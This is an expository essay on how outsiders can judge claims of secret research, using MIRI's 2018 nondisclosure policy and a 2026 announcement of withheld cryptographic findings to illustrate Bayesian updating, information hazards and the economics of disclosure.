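# Claims of secret research: what secrecy tells outsiders and how such claims can be checked

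## What a claim of withheld research asserts

A withheld claim is a public statement that a result exists, without the content others would need to check it. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit working on the theory of safe AI, had promising new lines of research and would keep most of its results internal. In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026).

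Early modern mathematicians often publicised a problem but guarded the solution, which only the ablest rivals could discover for themselves, as Koen Vermeir recounts in *Openness versus secrecy?* (2012). Computer scientists now routinely post their papers on a free public repository before peer review, and Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly. Openness helps even people who cannot follow the work, because they can rely on others who can. When someone claims to have withheld research, outsiders, meaning anyone who must judge the claim without access to its content, have only the speaker's word and whatever they can infer from the speaker's conduct.

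### Four assertions in one

Someone who claims to be withholding research asserts that it exists, that it is correct, that it matters, and that sharing it would do harm. The research could exist but be wrong, be correct but unimportant, or be important but harmless to share.

Withheld research can exist and still be wrong. A mathematician who announces a proof but keeps it private may really have forty pages, with a gap on page thirty. It can also be unclear what exists. Soares mostly described research directions, and compared MIRI's current work to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, hundreds of pages of good intuition about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Such material certainly exists, but not much of it is definite enough yet to be right or wrong.

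A result may be correct but matter very little. L'Orient Today reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms, and that the findings pose no threat to systems now in use. If the company had announced only "weaknesses in two algorithms", outsiders could easily have imagined something far worse. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would regard its new work as "of academic interest but of no practical interest". The sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906), thought it a typical error to suppose "that everything secret is something essential and significant", in the wording that Innes and Thiel quote in *Policing terror*.

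A result that matters may also be harmless to share. MIRI counted logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, among its real advances. Soares quotes MIRI board member Anna Salamon as saying that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it contained no practical engineering. Soares acknowledged that such fears can look "paranoid or silly" on reflection.

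Each part of the claim mostly depends on the ones before it, provided "matters" means that the result changes what somebody could do. The word needs that meaning because the genome of a lethal virus may be already known to virologists and still dangerous to share. Someone who gives each of the four parts a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier parts are true, should give the whole claim about 66 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the figure drops to about 41 per cent.

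The speaker also knows less about each successive part of the claim. People know whether they have a manuscript, but they can be wrong about whether it is correct, and more easily wrong about whether it is important. The claim of harm is a forecast of what strangers would do with the content, and withholding the content prevents anyone from testing that forecast. So an outsider who is satisfied that a speaker is honest has established that the manuscript exists and little more.

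Real announcements often leave one of the parts unspecified. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses exist and lie in "the underlying mathematics". But CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) that neither the companies nor the US government identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings weaken them or break them. People online made their own guesses about how important the findings were, and some feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be exposed within days or weeks.

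### Three explanations for the same words

An outsider who hears a claim of withheld research can explain it in three broad ways. The speaker may have a real and important result, may be sincere but have a result that is mistaken or minor, or may be bluffing.

A group's claim to have a real and important result is true if the result exists, is correct and is important, whether or not publishing it would cause harm. If the group withholds a major discovery because of a groundless fear, its secrecy is bad policy, but an outsider who believed it had found something important was right.

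Mistaken results and minor results share a hypothesis because they look alike to outsiders, though nobody inside the laboratory would confuse them. In both cases an honest person has a real document, but nothing in it would justify an outsider's trust. Sincere people can overrate their secrets without being foolish. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Nick Bostrom quotes in *Information Hazards* (2011), observed that access to deeper secrets brings higher status in a culture of secrecy, and he found it unsurprising that insiders there come to see publication as dangerous.

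A bluffer knows that he has less than he leads his audience to believe. In the extreme case he has nothing, but a speaker who has a minor result, knows it is minor and encourages the audience to think otherwise is also bluffing, even if everything he says is true. Distinguishing a bluff from a sincere error requires knowing what the speaker believed, which is hard to learn even afterwards. Vermeir notes that the supposed secrets of esoteric societies often turn out to be banal or empty when somebody exposes them, and that the dynamics of secrecy, more than any content, kept the societies going. A banal secret is consistent with a sincere claim about a minor result, while an empty one looks like a bluff, though plenty of members may have believed in it.

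### Neighbouring cases

Most unpublished research involves no withheld claim, because the ideas are half-formed or nobody has found the time to write them up. But one policy can cover both this research and claims that are deliberately withheld. MIRI called its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stay internal unless somebody decides to release them, and Soares gave five reasons for this. Three were that the group was in a hurry, that half-confused thoughts would not help many readers, and that exposition takes time from research. The other two concerned the danger that an insight might help people build more powerful AI. Under such a default, the absence of a particular paper is very weak evidence that the group considers its content dangerous, because the paper would be absent anyway.

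Deletion differs from withholding because the content was once public. Some people read it and some may have copies, so they can judge for themselves whether it was correct and important. The person who deletes it asks them to take on trust only the claim that it is harmful. Governments also retract access to material they have released. A US executive order of March 2003 permitted officials to reclassify documents they had previously declassified, as David Pozen mentions in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). People who never saw the deleted content are in much the same position as if it had been withheld, except that they can look for someone who saw it.

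Pozen adopts a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is keeping something from them but not what it is, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. For example, an employee may know that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what people said there. The secret would be deep if she had no idea that the meeting took place. Pozen treats the two as ends of a continuum, along which secrets vary by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they know it.

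A claim of withheld research always produces a shallow secret, because it tells outsiders that there is something they don't know. The cryptographic weaknesses were a deep secret to the general public while only the companies and the US government knew of them, and became a shallow one when they were announced. Scheppele cared about the difference for moral reasons, because only the target of a shallow secret can decide whether to investigate. The difference also affects the evidence, since outsiders see only the claims that somebody chose to make. A laboratory with a truly alarming result might not mention it at all, so announced secrets are not a representative sample of all secrets.

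### Information hazards

The usual justification for withholding a result is that it poses an information hazard. Bostrom defines this as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help an agent to cause it. He deliberately excludes false information, though it can also do damage. Somebody who calls an unpublished result an information hazard is therefore asserting that it is correct, and an outsider who accepts the label accepts that assertion too, perhaps without realizing it.

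Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information is passed on. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. His examples include using a fission reaction to make a bomb and growing bacteria in a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. There are a great many possible ways to do harm, so a worried expert who singles out the most potent ones shortens an adversary's search.

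How vague a speaker needs to be depends on the type of hazard. If the danger lies in the data, the speaker can describe the finding in general terms and say how much it matters, while withholding the sequence or the code. If the danger lies in the idea, even a decent summary gives it away. With an attention hazard, even naming the field may be unwise. So an outsider can reasonably ask what type of hazard a speaker has in mind, and should be less patient with vagueness if it is a data hazard.

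Announcing that research is being withheld also reveals information. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. He adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The more dangerous the research, the stronger the case for not mentioning it, so a sincere speaker needs a separate reason to announce it. Anthropic and OpenAI had one, since they wanted people to move to newer cryptographic standards faster.

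None of this shows that a given hazard is large. Bostrom's paper lists ways that true information can cause harm, but it does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist.

### Arrow's information paradox

A withheld result would be hard to value even if it posed no danger. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that competitive markets would very likely devote too few resources to producing knowledge, partly because buyers cannot judge the value of information before they have it. If an engineer offers a smelting company a method for cutting its fuel bill, the company cannot tell what the method is worth until the engineer explains it. After the explanation,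 the company has the information and no longer needs to pay for it. If the engineer refuses to explain, the company has to bid without knowing what it is buying.

Arrow saw that property rights would remove the problem. An inventor with a secure right to the use of an idea can show it to anyone and still charge for it. He doubted that the law could ever fully secure such rights, because using an idea in production reveals information about it, employees move between firms, and it is hard to define the boundary between similar items of information. Without full rights, a buyer may value an idea at the past average for information of its kind. Suppose ten engineers come to the smelter with secret methods, one worth $1 million and nine worth nothing. A company that pays each of them the average, $100,000, overpays nine and badly underpays the one with the valuable method.

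The argument applies even when nobody is selling anything. A donor deciding whether to fund closed research needs to know how good it is, and can find out only by seeing it. Soares listed among the drawbacks of MIRI's policy that prospective donors, seeing less of the work, would find it harder to know whether it was worth supporting. A regulator faces much the same problem when a company cites a secret finding to request a new rule or an exemption from an old one, because the regulator must decide how to use public authority without being able to examine the finding. Readers have less at stake, since they give only belief and attention, but a reader who decides to defer to someone's secret knowledge may keep deferring for years.

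Hazardous information makes the paradox worse in one respect. Arrow's engineer loses a fee by talking, and a buyer could in principle make up the loss. But when a speaker stays silent to prevent harm to third parties, no payment makes the content safe to show. Patents don't help either, because a patent publishes the invention. It also gives the owner a right to sue people who use the invention without permission, but that will not deter someone who wants the information to do damage.

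Donors who cannot see the research can only judge it by the average quality of similar work, and they have to choose what counts as similar. A donor considering MIRI in 2018 could look at the results it had already published, which Soares listed at some length, and assume that the unpublished ones would be about as good. A more sceptical donor could look at all the groups that have asked for money based on work they would not show. The two averages may be very different, and Arrow's argument does not determine which to use.

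## How far secrecy should change an outsider's belief

Whichever average a donor starts from, the refusal to share is one more piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. In its odds form, the rule compares two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are rival hypotheses, such as "the result is real and important" and "it is not". $E$ is the evidence, here the words "we cannot share this". $P$ means probability and the bar means "given", so $P(E \mid H_1)$ is the probability that the speaker would say those words if $H_1$ were true. $P(H_1)$ is the prior, the probability an outsider gives $H_1$ before hearing the words, and $P(H_1 \mid E)$ is the posterior, the probability the outsider should give it afterwards. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which often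 come from a base rate, the rate at which claims of that kind turn out to be right. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if $H_1$ is true than if $H_2$ is.

Alan Turing stated the same rule in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper on codebreaking. The paper was secret for some 70 years, until the British signals agency GCHQ released it, as Schneier (2012) noted in *Alan Turing Cryptanalysis Papers*. Turing supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in their beds, and that only a quarter of other men do. For a man who died in his bed, the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7, and the posterior odds are 2 to 3. The evidence favours heart failure, but heart failure is still the less likely explanation. Similarly,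 secrecy can make a claim of secret research more likely to be true and still leave it probably false.

### An invented example

Suppose a small laboratory announces an important result and, when asked for details, replies "we cannot share this". The numbers in this example are invented. Before hearing the reply, an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the result is real and important, a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory is sincere but its result is mistaken or minor, and a 30 per cent chance that it is bluffing.

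The outsider then guesses how likely each sort of laboratory is to give that answer. The guess is 0.6 for a laboratory with a real and important result, since important results are more often dangerous. It is 0.5 for one with a mistaken or minor result, because that laboratory believes in its result nearly as firmly and worries nearly as much. It is 0.3 for a bluffer, which could give another excuse instead, such as promising a paper next year.

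The tutorial *Bayes' rule, odds form* uses suspects from the board game Cluedo to show how to weigh three hypotheses at once, by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and comparing the products.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of "we cannot share this" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and important | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 13% |
| Sincere but mistaken or minor | 60% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 67% |
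| Bluff | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 20% |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors.

The chance that the laboratory is sincere has risen from 70 to 80 per cent, but the chance that it has a real and important result has risen only from 10 to 13 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and here secrecy makes bluffing less likely. Most of the probability that bluffing loses goes to a sincere mistake, because that was the most likely explanation to begin with. Secrecy does very little to help an outsider distinguish a sincere mistake from a real result. If the outsider knew that the laboratory was honest, its refusal to share would raise the chance of a real and important result from one in seven to one in six.

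Turing measured evidence in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and one multiplies them by about 1.26. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), his wartime assistant I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. In the example, the likelihood ratio for "real and important" against everything else is 1.38, or 1.4 decibans, so an outsider who is much more impressed after such a refusal has overreacted.

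The posteriors depend only on the relative sizes of the three likelihoods. They would be the same if every type of laboratory gave this answer a tenth as often, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03. A rare and dramatic refusal can therefore still be weak evidence.

### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose the laboratory shows its work to an outside expert, who endorses it. The expert would endorse a real and important result with probability 0.9, a mistaken or minor one with probability 0.15, and a bluff with probability 0.05. Multiplying again gives 0.054, 0.045 and 0.0045, so the chance of a real and important result rises to about 52 per cent. The chance of a mistaken or minor result falls to 43 per cent, and that of a bluff to 4 per cent. The endorsement provides about 8.5 decibans of evidence, six times as much as the secrecy.

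This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. In his example of the dead man, Turing states that among men who died of heart failure, those who slept on the ground floor must be no more likely than the rest to have died in bed, and that the same must hold among men who died of other causes. For the laboratory, bluffers who refuse to share, for example, must be no better at finding a friendly reviewer than other bluffers. This condition could easily fail, because a laboratory that shares nothing with the public also chooses who sees its work.

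A reviewer may also be too close to the laboratory to judge it well. Suppose the expert is an old colleague who would endorse a real result with probability 0.9, but also a sincere mistake with probability 0.6 and a bluff with probability 0.3. The same endorsement then raises the chance of a real and important result from 13 per cent to only 21. Even an honest colleague may endorse a mistake, since people trained in the same school can find the same bad step convincing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI systems similarly adopt another source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible.

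How much a second expert's endorsement adds depends on how independent it is of the first. If the second expert is as accurate as the first and judges separately, the chance that the result is real and important rises from 52 to 87 per cent. If the second merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 52 per cent. If the second repeats the first half the time and otherwise judges separately, it rises to 64 per cent. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which concerns the use of interviews and documents to test explanations of events, warns that treating linked observations, such as several reports of the same event, as separate overstates the evidence. Twenty news stories about one company's announcement are much closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. The same applies when a company asks several AI agents to check a secret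 proof. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* notes that three agents that share a model family or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

Outsiders often learn of a review only from the laboratory that arranged it, which weakens the evidence more than one might expect. In a toy case from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), someone draws a ball from one of two boxes, rolls a die, and then announces the ball's colour, lying if the die shows a six. Seeing a white ball would provide 11 decibans of evidence in favour of one box. Hearing it announced as white provides only 5.8, so a one-in-six chance of a lie removes about half of the evidence.

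### The threshold problem

The likelihoods in the example depend on how readily a laboratory withholds results. Two laboratories, again invented, are scrupulously honest, and one in ten of each laboratory's results is important. The first withholds a result only if it thinks harm is more likely than not, so it withholds 40 per cent of its important results and 2 per cent of its minor ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20, and when this laboratory withholds a result, an outsider should raise the chance that the result is important from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

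The second laboratory withholds anything with even a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Hardly any research on a sensitive subject is certain to be safe, so it withholds 98 per cent of its important results and 90 per cent of its minor ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, so the outsider should raise the probability that a withheld result is important from 10 per cent to 11. Both laboratories truthfully say that they are withholding the work because it may be dangerous.

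It may be sensible to withhold research even when the chance of danger is low. If a leak would do a thousand times as much harm as publication would do good, a 1 per cent chance of danger is more than enough reason to keep quiet. But then the decision to withhold mostly reflects how bad the harm would be, and an outsider cannot infer from it that the harm is at all likely. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models a source by the chance that it reports something if it is true and the chance that it reports it if it is false. When the two are equal, the source is a "randomizer", and its reports should not change belief. The same applies to the secrecy of a laboratory that withholds everything, because it would withhold the research whether or not it was dangerous.

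MIRI's 2018 policy set a low threshold for withholding research. Soares wrote that many insights related to AI alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", meaning they might help people build more powerful AI. He also said MIRI would usually release a result only when it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Outsiders rarely know a laboratory's threshold for withholding results, but they may know roughly what share it withholds. The posterior probability that a withheld result is important can be no greater than the prior divided by that share. If a laboratory withholds 90 per cent of its results, a prior of 10 per cent can rise to about 11 per cent at most. MIRI planned to withhold most of its results, so withholding a particular one could not double the probability that it was important. Secrecy could be stronger evidence of importance if a group published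 more of its ordinary work.

### Silence, and claims without a deadline

If secrecy counts in favour of a claim, its absence must count against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the general rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: before the evidence arrives, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the prior. In the invented example, the laboratory had a 45 per cent chance of answering "we cannot share this", which raised the chance of a real and important result to 13.3 per cent. The other possible answers had a combined chance of 55 per cent and, taken together, would have lowered the chance of such a result to 7.3 per cent. The weighted average is 10 per cent, which was the outsider's prior.

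Yudkowsky takes his example of reasoning that violates conservation of expected evidence from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches try to appear virtuous. An admirer of a research group can reason in the same way, taking each paper as proof of its talent and each missing paper as proof that it has found something too important to print. The law also helps check guessed likelihoods. If a refusal to answer raises the chance of a real result, the other possible answers should, on balance, lower it. An outsider who can't accept that has probably put too much weight on the refusal.

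Silence after the announcement is also evidence. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* gives the ordinary Bayesian definition: an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Suppose a real and important result would leave a visible trace within five years half the time, perhaps because a rival rediscovers it or the laboratory releases it. Suppose a mistaken or minor result would do so 10 per cent of the time, and a bluff 5 per cent. If five years pass without a trace, and no reviewer has seen the work, the chance of a real and important result falls from 13 per cent to 8 per cent.

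That inference works only if outsiders had reason to expect a trace. Soares called for "potentially very long delays" before releasing insights, because it can take years to see where an insight leads, and he set no date. When a group says in advance that it may stay silent indefinitely, its silence fits success and failure almost equally well. The group may have good reasons for this, but outsiders can no longer count the passage of time against its claim. By the conservation law, if continued silence cannot lower an outsider's belief, there cannot be much chance that an end to the silence will raise it.

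A laboratory has something to lose if it sets a deadline, by saying that others will rediscover its result by 2030 or that it will release the details by then. Yudkowsky notes that scientists write down their predictions beforehand for a similar reason. An outsider can do this even if the laboratory won't. Somebody who wrote in 2026 "if nothing has appeared by 2031, I'll halve my estimate" would find it harder to explain away the silence in 2031.

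### Believing a claim and acting on it

An outsider may be right to prepare for something that is probably false. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true, $L$ the loss that preparation would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of preparing. Preparing has the lower expected loss when

$$pL > C$$

or, equivalently, when $p$ is greater than $C/L$.

A hospital might hear a claim that the encryption protecting its patients' records has a secret weakness. Replacing the encryption would cost £1 million, but if the weakness is real and the hospital does nothing, it will lose £20 million. The hospital should therefore replace the encryption if it thinks the chance that the weakness is real is above 5 per cent. At 13 per cent it should act, even though its managers think the claim is probably wrong. If the replacement cost £15 million, the threshold would be 75 per cent, so the hospital should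 keep the old system even if its managers put the chance at 52 per cent and think the claim is probably right.

In December 2026, the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive American government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (newer methods meant to resist quantum computers), partly because of findings that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). The companies brought their own moves forward to 2027 from several years later, according to Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026), but CyberScoop reported that they told the public there was no immediate threat. An operator who had never seen the mathematics and doubted that it amounted to much could still reasonably comply, because the move was coming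 anyway and complying only meant making it sooner.

A bluffer can exploit this rule because the speaker often supplies the size of the loss as well as the claim. If someone tells the hospital that it stands to lose £2 billion, the rule justifies spending £1 million even at a probability of one in a thousand. The hospital can protect itself by estimating $L$ independently, since it knows what its own records are worth and what a breach would cost. It then needs the speaker only for $p$. When outsiders have no independent idea of the stakes, as with many claims about future technology, they should be much slower to let a large $L$ make up for a small $p$.

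A claim can be likely enough to justify one action but not another. A donor might fund closed research that has a 13 per cent chance of being real and important, much as an investor backs a start-up that will probably fail. But bad laws could do far more harm than a wasted grant, so the same 13 per cent chance may be far too low to justify following the group's advice on what laws to pass.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

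Nobody has measured how often bluffers say "we cannot share this", so outsiders have to guess, and one who wants a particular answer can choose estimates that produce it. Turing also relied on guesses, and did so openly. Three intercepted messages all had V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th, and he wanted to know whether this was a rule of the cipher. He put the prior probability of a rule at about one in five million by multiplying several figures, one of which he described as "a complete guess". But three such coincidences are so improbable without a rule that the likelihood ratio was about 300 million, which made the posterior odds about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. If his prior had been ten times too high, the posterior odds would still have been about 6 to 1.

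A withheld claim is too weak as evidence to correct a bad prior. With a likelihood ratio of 1.38, somebody who starts at 1 per cent ends at 1.4, and somebody who starts at 50 ends at 58. The objection is therefore right about the final level of belief, which comes almost entirely from the prior. Two people who disagree about a research group before it goes quiet will disagree about as much afterwards. To form a more accurate belief, they need a good base rate, and for that they have to find out how past secrets turned out.

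The objection is weaker against the size and direction of the change. The economist Paul Milgrom proved in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if a signal becomes steadily more probable as the quality of the hidden thing rises, it is good news for every prior that isn't already certain. If it is equally probable at every level of quality, it is neutral for every prior. So an outsider doesn't need to know that the likelihoods are exactly 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. If they come in that order, the refusal should raise the chance of a real and important result and lower the chance of a bluff, whatever the starting point.

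The order alone doesn't determine how much belief should change, but rough ratios limit the change. In the example, a real result makes the refusal 1.2 times as likely as a sincere mistake does, and twice as likely as a bluff does. Against any mixture of those two alternatives, the likelihood ratio is between 1.2 and 2, so a prior of 10 per cent rises to between about 12 and 18 per cent. Anyone who argues that secrecy raises the probability to 50 per cent needs a likelihood ratio of 9, and so has to explain why laboratories with real and important results would refuse nine times as often as all the others.

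The order of the three likelihoods could also be wrong. Turing warned that we must always allow for "other theories not yet suggested", and a laboratory may stay silent for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a contract with a sponsor. If half of all laboratories had signed such contracts, whatever the quality of their work, the likelihoods would rise to 0.8, 0.75 and 0.65. Their order would stay the same, but they would be closer together, and the chance of a real and important result would fall from 13 per cent to 11.

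The most doubtful input is the 0.3 for bluffers, which assumes that they use the excuse only half as often as laboratories with a real and important result. If bluffers used it with probability 0.8, the refusal would leave the chance of such a result at exactly 10 per cent. If they used it more often than that, the refusal would lower the chance.

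## Why empty claims can hide among real ones

Bluffers say "we cannot share this" more often when they gain more from saying it. If outsiders took every refusal as an admission of weakness, the excuse would be useless to a bluffer. Around 1980, economists showed that buyers in some markets should treat a seller's silence this way. Their argument depends on conditions that withheld research does not meet, so outsiders can easily mistake a laboratory with a poor result for one with a dangerous result.

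### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may write any true statement on the box, even a vague one, or write nothing, but he may not lie.

Suppose that every number of apples is equally likely, and that buyers at first assume a blank box holds the average, 50. A seller with 80 apples loses money by leaving his box blank, so he labels it, and so does everyone else with more than 50. Buyers then realise that a blank box holds at most 50 apples, and 25 on average. Sellers with between 25 and 50 apples now have a reason to label theirs, which lowers the average for a blank box to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues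 until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it.

Grossman reasons in one step that a buyer who sees an unlabelled box should conclude it has no apples, because a seller with three could have written "at least three". For the same reason, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller, by asking who would profit from saying so little.

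In the paper that contains his theorem about good news, Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman holds back is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. In a second version, the buyer has time to consider only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he saw. If a laboratory chooses which papers to publish in the same way, a donor should not assume that its unpublished work is about as good as its published work.

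### Why the argument fails for research

Withheld research lacks three features of Grossman's example: the seller can label a box for free with the number of items inside, buyers can check the label by counting, and buyers know that the seller knows the number.

Disclosing research can be costly. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001) surveys theories of what companies reveal to investors, including Verrecchia's own 1983 model, in which disclosure has a cost, for instance because it helps competitors. Suppose labeling a box costs the seller the price of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave their boxes blank, and buyers pay for ten apples per blank box. A seller with exactly 20 gets the same either way, because with a label he would be paid for 20 apples but spend the price of ten on labeling. Buyers know that blank boxes hold fewer apples than average, but sellers with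 the fewest apples can still hide among those with slightly more.

A label costs the same for every box, so only poor boxes stay blank. But publishing research often does the most harm when the results are the most powerful, so the best results may stay hidden along with the worst. Verrecchia notes that the costs of disclosure can fade with time, which would explain why some companies delay news they eventually release. The danger of a research result may fade too, for example once people have replaced the systems it threatens.

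Outsiders may also not know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' future earnings. One answer, as Verrecchia explains, is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information. Suppose labels are free again, but one apple seller in ten has lost count and honestly leaves his box blank. These sellers' boxes hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who know they have fewer than 24 also leave theirs blank, and buyers pay for 24 apples when they buy a blank box. About a third of the blank boxes belong to sellers who have lost count, and the rest to sellers who are hiding a low count. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example, in which a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. When the tests show the product is poor,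 the seller says nothing and lets buyers suppose the tests were inconclusive.

Milgrom saw that his proof assumes a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested studying sellers whose stock of information nobody can verify. Outsiders likewise cannot verify a laboratory's stock of unpublished results.

Finally, outsiders can't check a claim of withheld research. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check after the sale, with a doctor's statement that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The doctor's statement is too vague to verify, and explaining his real contribution to a patient might take four years of medical school. "We have an important result" is vague in the same way. Even when all of Grossman's conditions hold, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence, and experimenters have tested whether people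 do.

### An invented example with dangerous results

In this invented example, laboratories have results whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each laboratory wants as much credit as possible. Results above 90 are too dangerous to publish, so laboratories that have them say "we cannot share this". Every other laboratory can either publish and get credit for the exact quality of its result, or say the same thing. Outsiders can't tell apart the laboratories that withhold results, so they credit each with the average quality of that group.

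If only the dangerous group stayed silent, a silent laboratory would earn 95 points, so every other laboratory would do better to stay silent too. If they all did, each would earn 50, and those with results between 50 and 90 would do better to publish. Once they had published, a silent laboratory would earn 36.7, so those with results between 36.7 and 50 would publish as well. The average for silent laboratories would then fall to 34.8 and hardly change after that.

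To find exactly where it stops, let $x$ be the quality at which a laboratory gets the same credit either way. Out of every hundred laboratories, $x$ have lower quality than this and stay silent. Their average quality is $x/2$, so their qualities add up to $x^2/2$. The ten dangerous results average 95 and add up to 950. The average of the silent group must equal $x$:

$$\frac{x^2/2 + 950}{x + 10} = x$$

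This simplifies to $x^2 + 20x - 1900 = 0$, and the positive solution is $x = \sqrt{2000} - 10$, or about 34.7. So 44.7 of every hundred laboratories stay silent, and only ten of those, about 22 per cent, have dangerous results.

Unravelling starts here as it does with the apples, but it stops because the dangerous results stay in the silent group and keep its average up. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous result gets only 34.7 points for work worth 95 on average, so it loses about 60. The bluffers' total gains exactly equal these laboratories' total losses.

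After hearing a refusal, an outsider should raise the chance that the laboratory has one of the very best results from 10 per cent to 22. But the outsider should also lower the expected quality of its result from 50 to 34.7, because most of the silent laboratories are hiding poor work. Whether a refusal is encouraging therefore depends on whether the outsider is looking only for a breakthrough or wants to know how good the typical secret is.

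When dangerous results are rarer, a larger share of refusals to publish are empty. Suppose that only results above 99 are too dangerous to publish. The cutoff below which laboratories bluff falls to about 13, so fewer of them bluff. But there are about 13 bluffers for every laboratory with a dangerous result, up from about 3.5, so only 7 per cent of the silent laboratories have one.

The example leaves out sincere mistakes. A laboratory that believes its result is worth 95 when it is worth 20 would also withhold it, without meaning to bluff. Such mistakes make every laboratory's silence weaker evidence of a valuable result. On the other hand, many real laboratories have scruples about lying, and some bluffers fear being found out.

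### Cheap talk and costly signals

Bluffers in the example can copy the dangerous group because a false claim is as easy to make as a true one. Economists call such claims cheap talk. According to Verrecchia, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey part of what the speaker knows if the interests of speaker and listener are not too far apart. A laboratory that only wants credit will call every result important, but one that wants hospitals to replace weak encryption without wasting money on a false alarm has some reason not to exaggerate.

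A second audience can also make cheap talk more believable. Verrecchia describes work showing that managers may be more credible when both investors and competitors are listening, because the two react differently to the same news. A laboratory that says it has found something dangerous may attract donors, but also regulators. If it expects the regulators to make its work harder, it has less reason to exaggerate.

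A costly signal is an act that is a much greater burden for someone whose claim is false. The standard model is Michael Spence's, from 1973, in which employers can't see how able applicants are but can see how much education they have. *Too cool for school* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) explains that in such models a seemingly wasteful act can be evidence of hidden quality, because it is less of a burden for high-quality people. In the paper's example, low-productivity applicants are worth 400 to an employer and medium-productivity ones 700. If medium applicants mention their good grades, a low applicant could gain 300 by falsely claiming the same. Mentioning grades is convincing only if the risk of getting caught gives the liar an expected loss of at least 300.

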